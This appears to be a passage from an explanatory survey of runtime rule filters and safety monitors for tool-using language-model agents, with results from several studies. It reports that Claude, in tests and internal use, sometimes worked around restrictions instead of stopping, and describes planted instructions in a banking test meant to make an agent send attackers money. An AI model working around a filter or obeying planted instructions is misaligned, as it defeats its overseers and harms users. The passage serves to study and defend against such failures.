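One test used a simulated household robot that a language model controlled. Adding rules reduced the share of hazardous instructions the robot carried out from as much as 79%, depending on the type of hazard, to zero. The rules also reduced the share of harmless tasks it completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. Because the rules came from descriptions of the hazards in the test, the result shows that the rule language can express such rules, but it provides little evidence about hazards that nobody has described yet.

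A second test gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent refused many of them and tried to run a program 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of these programs (79%). They flagged none in two categories, because the agent's code didn't contain the flaw that the instruction asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91%. Most of the remaining misses were programs that could leak information through side effects such as timing. The rules caught only 3 of those 25 programs.

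The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. About one alarm in six was therefore false, even though every instruction in the test was meant to be risky.

Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds, while the agents needed 10 to 25 seconds per task. If a rule requires the user's input, the agent has to wait for a reply, so false alarms can cause much longer delays than the checks.

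Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write the rules. For the household robot, about 96% of the cases that o1's rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. One rule meant to prevent damage from liquids banned all pouring, including watering plants. Another did not flag putting a kettle filled with wine on the stove. For self-driving cars, the hand-written rules prevented violations in all eight traffic scenarios, while o1's rules did so in five.

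### Compiling rules from a written policy

Many organisations already have written policies, and a language model can translate them into rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) found that the translations often contain errors that make a rule unusable. One clause required agents to authenticate the user before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users, so the agent could never start.

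Their compiler checks each candidate rule against the tool descriptions and repairs or rejects any rule that does not match them. This check caught 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a shop. The finished rules run without a language model and take microseconds per call. They rely only on what the tools return and what the user writes, so an agent cannot satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer has agreed.

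Yu and colleagues tested the rules on simulated customer service with an open model of 26 billion parameters. With the rules in place, the share of the airline agent's booking changes and similar calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The agent made far fewer such calls, 116 instead of 353, but the number that complied hardly changed, from 119 to 113. For the shop, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, and the number of compliant calls rose. The airline improvement is smaller if the policy is read as letting a customer confirm several changes at once, because the violation rate without rules was then 36.8%.

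A separate banking test shows why rules should not depend too closely on the current task. Attackers had planted instructions in the agent's documents to make it send them money. Yu and colleagues ran their own system alongside *Progent* (2025), which combines general rules with rules that a language model writes for each request.

| Filter | Planted instructions that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
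|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

Most of Progent's failures occurred when a user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. A rule written from that request could not specify the right recipient. The NOMOS rule came from the bank's policy and, for every task, permitted payments only to recipients the user had named or paid before. It also blocked a legitimate payment to an account that appeared only on the bill. The test had 16 ordinary tasks, too few to show which system interferes less with legitimate work.

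### What an agent does after a refusal

A frozen language model can react to a refusal because the refusal becomes part of the text from which it chooses its next action. It can therefore change its plan within a single task without any learning, unlike the delivery robot that keeps proposing the forbidden corridor.

Tools often carry out any correctly formatted call, even one that the policy forbids, and a wrong change to a booking may make it impossible to finish the user's task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) finds that blocking forbidden calls can improve both compliance and task success. Yu and colleagues cite its result for GPT-4o mini, whose success rate on airline tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with four hand-written checks.

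The agent may also look for another way to do what the filter refused. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken a number of unintended actions during tests and internal use, often working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that not only blocks the tool call but also ends the task and alerts a person when it detects an attempt to escape a test environment.

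In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) measured how refusals affect later actions by running the same agent with and without a filter. A language model judged each call, and the agent again faced planted instructions. Each row covers 949 runs.

| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Model with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
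| Model with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped nearly all attacks, but mainly by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In another comparison of 389 matched runs, the larger judge prevented 29 attacks that succeeded without it, while 22 others succeeded only when it was on. Ray concludes that blocking a call changes what the agent proposes next, so testing a filter on recordings of an unfiltered agent can't reliably predict its effect.

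### Why checking single calls is weaker than a safe set

An agent may be allowed to read a patient's record and to send emails, but it can leak the record by reading it and then emailing it. A filter that checks each tool call separately will miss this. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites a collection of attacks that combine harmless-looking calls and succeed more than 90% of the time.

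Part of the solution is for the filter to keep track of earlier calls. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose analysing an agent's work for hazards beforehand and deriving rules about sequences of calls and flows of data. Broad rules of this kind can cause many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of recorded runs in which general rules flagged about 70% of harmful runs but also 29% of benign ones. In *ToolGuardian* (2026), specific rules classified all eight combinations of calls correctly, but the researchers had designed the rules and the test cases together.

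A filter that remembers past actions is enough to enforce some rules. For example, it can enforce a daily limit on payments by adding up the day's payments and refusing any that would take the total over the limit. Ray proves that such a filter can enforce a rule without blocking anything permitted if every violation shows up after finitely many actions and the filter can recognise it from the record. The proof assumes accurate information about each call, but a judgement such as "this email contains private data" can be wrong. The proof also assumes that refusing a call never breaks the rule. The payment limit meets this second assumption because an agent that has not overspent can always comply by paying nothing more, so the safe set contains every state in which the agent has not yet broken the rule.

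That changes when harm can occur without any further action by the agent. Suppose vaccines may spend at most 30 minutes outside a refrigerator, and a hospital's assistant books a courier to take a box to a ward 20 minutes away. The booking breaks no rule, but the ward's refrigerator turns out to be full, and the nearest free one is 20 minutes back. Only 10 minutes remain when the box arrives, so the assistant can no longer prevent a violation. A filter that refuses all the assistant's further calls leaves the vaccines unrefrigerated.

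The filter would have needed a model of travel times and refrigerator space to block the booking. The engineers who computed the shield for the water tank had a model of the tank. A rule engine for tool calls normally has no model of its environment, so it cannot determine which permitted calls lead to an unavoidable violation. The owner can add a rule that requires a free refrigerator before each booking, but somebody has to foresee the problem, and each new task can create other problems.

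One alternative is to learn the risks from experience. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's situations into a small number of states, such as "stove on, agent outside the kitchen", and counts how often each state follows another in recorded runs. It uses these counts to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and steps in when the probability falls below a threshold. With a household agent, asking the model to plan again at that point reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with replanning.

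These probabilities describe what the agent usually did in the recorded runs, whereas a safe set describes what it could still do to avoid failure. The estimates may therefore be wrong for a new agent or an unfamiliar task. Experts also have to choose suitable states for each field.

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) try to learn the safe set itself. They train a small language model in a simulator to estimate how close the agent will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible. The same model also outputs the fallback action.

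In the main test, a language model steered a simulated car around obstacles from a written description of the scene. When the trained filter drove the car by itself, it reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 85% for a filter that knew the car's exact position. GPT-5, with only minimal reasoning and no special training, did so in 40%. The trained filter also improved the driving of three other language models without being retrained for each one.

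Pandya and colleagues also built a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. Even with a good fallback policy, it hardly increased the number of safe arrivals, because its warnings came too late for the car to turn away. Their own filter overestimated safety in some situations and detected only 56% of the actions from which its fallback could not recover.

Another test of the method used a shopping agent that had to bring a basket's total below $50 by removing at most five items. Removing a cheap item breaks no rule, but it can use up a removal the agent needs for an expensive one. The trained filter succeeded with seven of eight baskets, as did GPT-4o without special training.

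The method needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and the rule has to stay the same after training. Simulators for driving already exist, but for a hospital assistant that books couriers and pays invoices, somebody would first have to build a simulator of the hospital.
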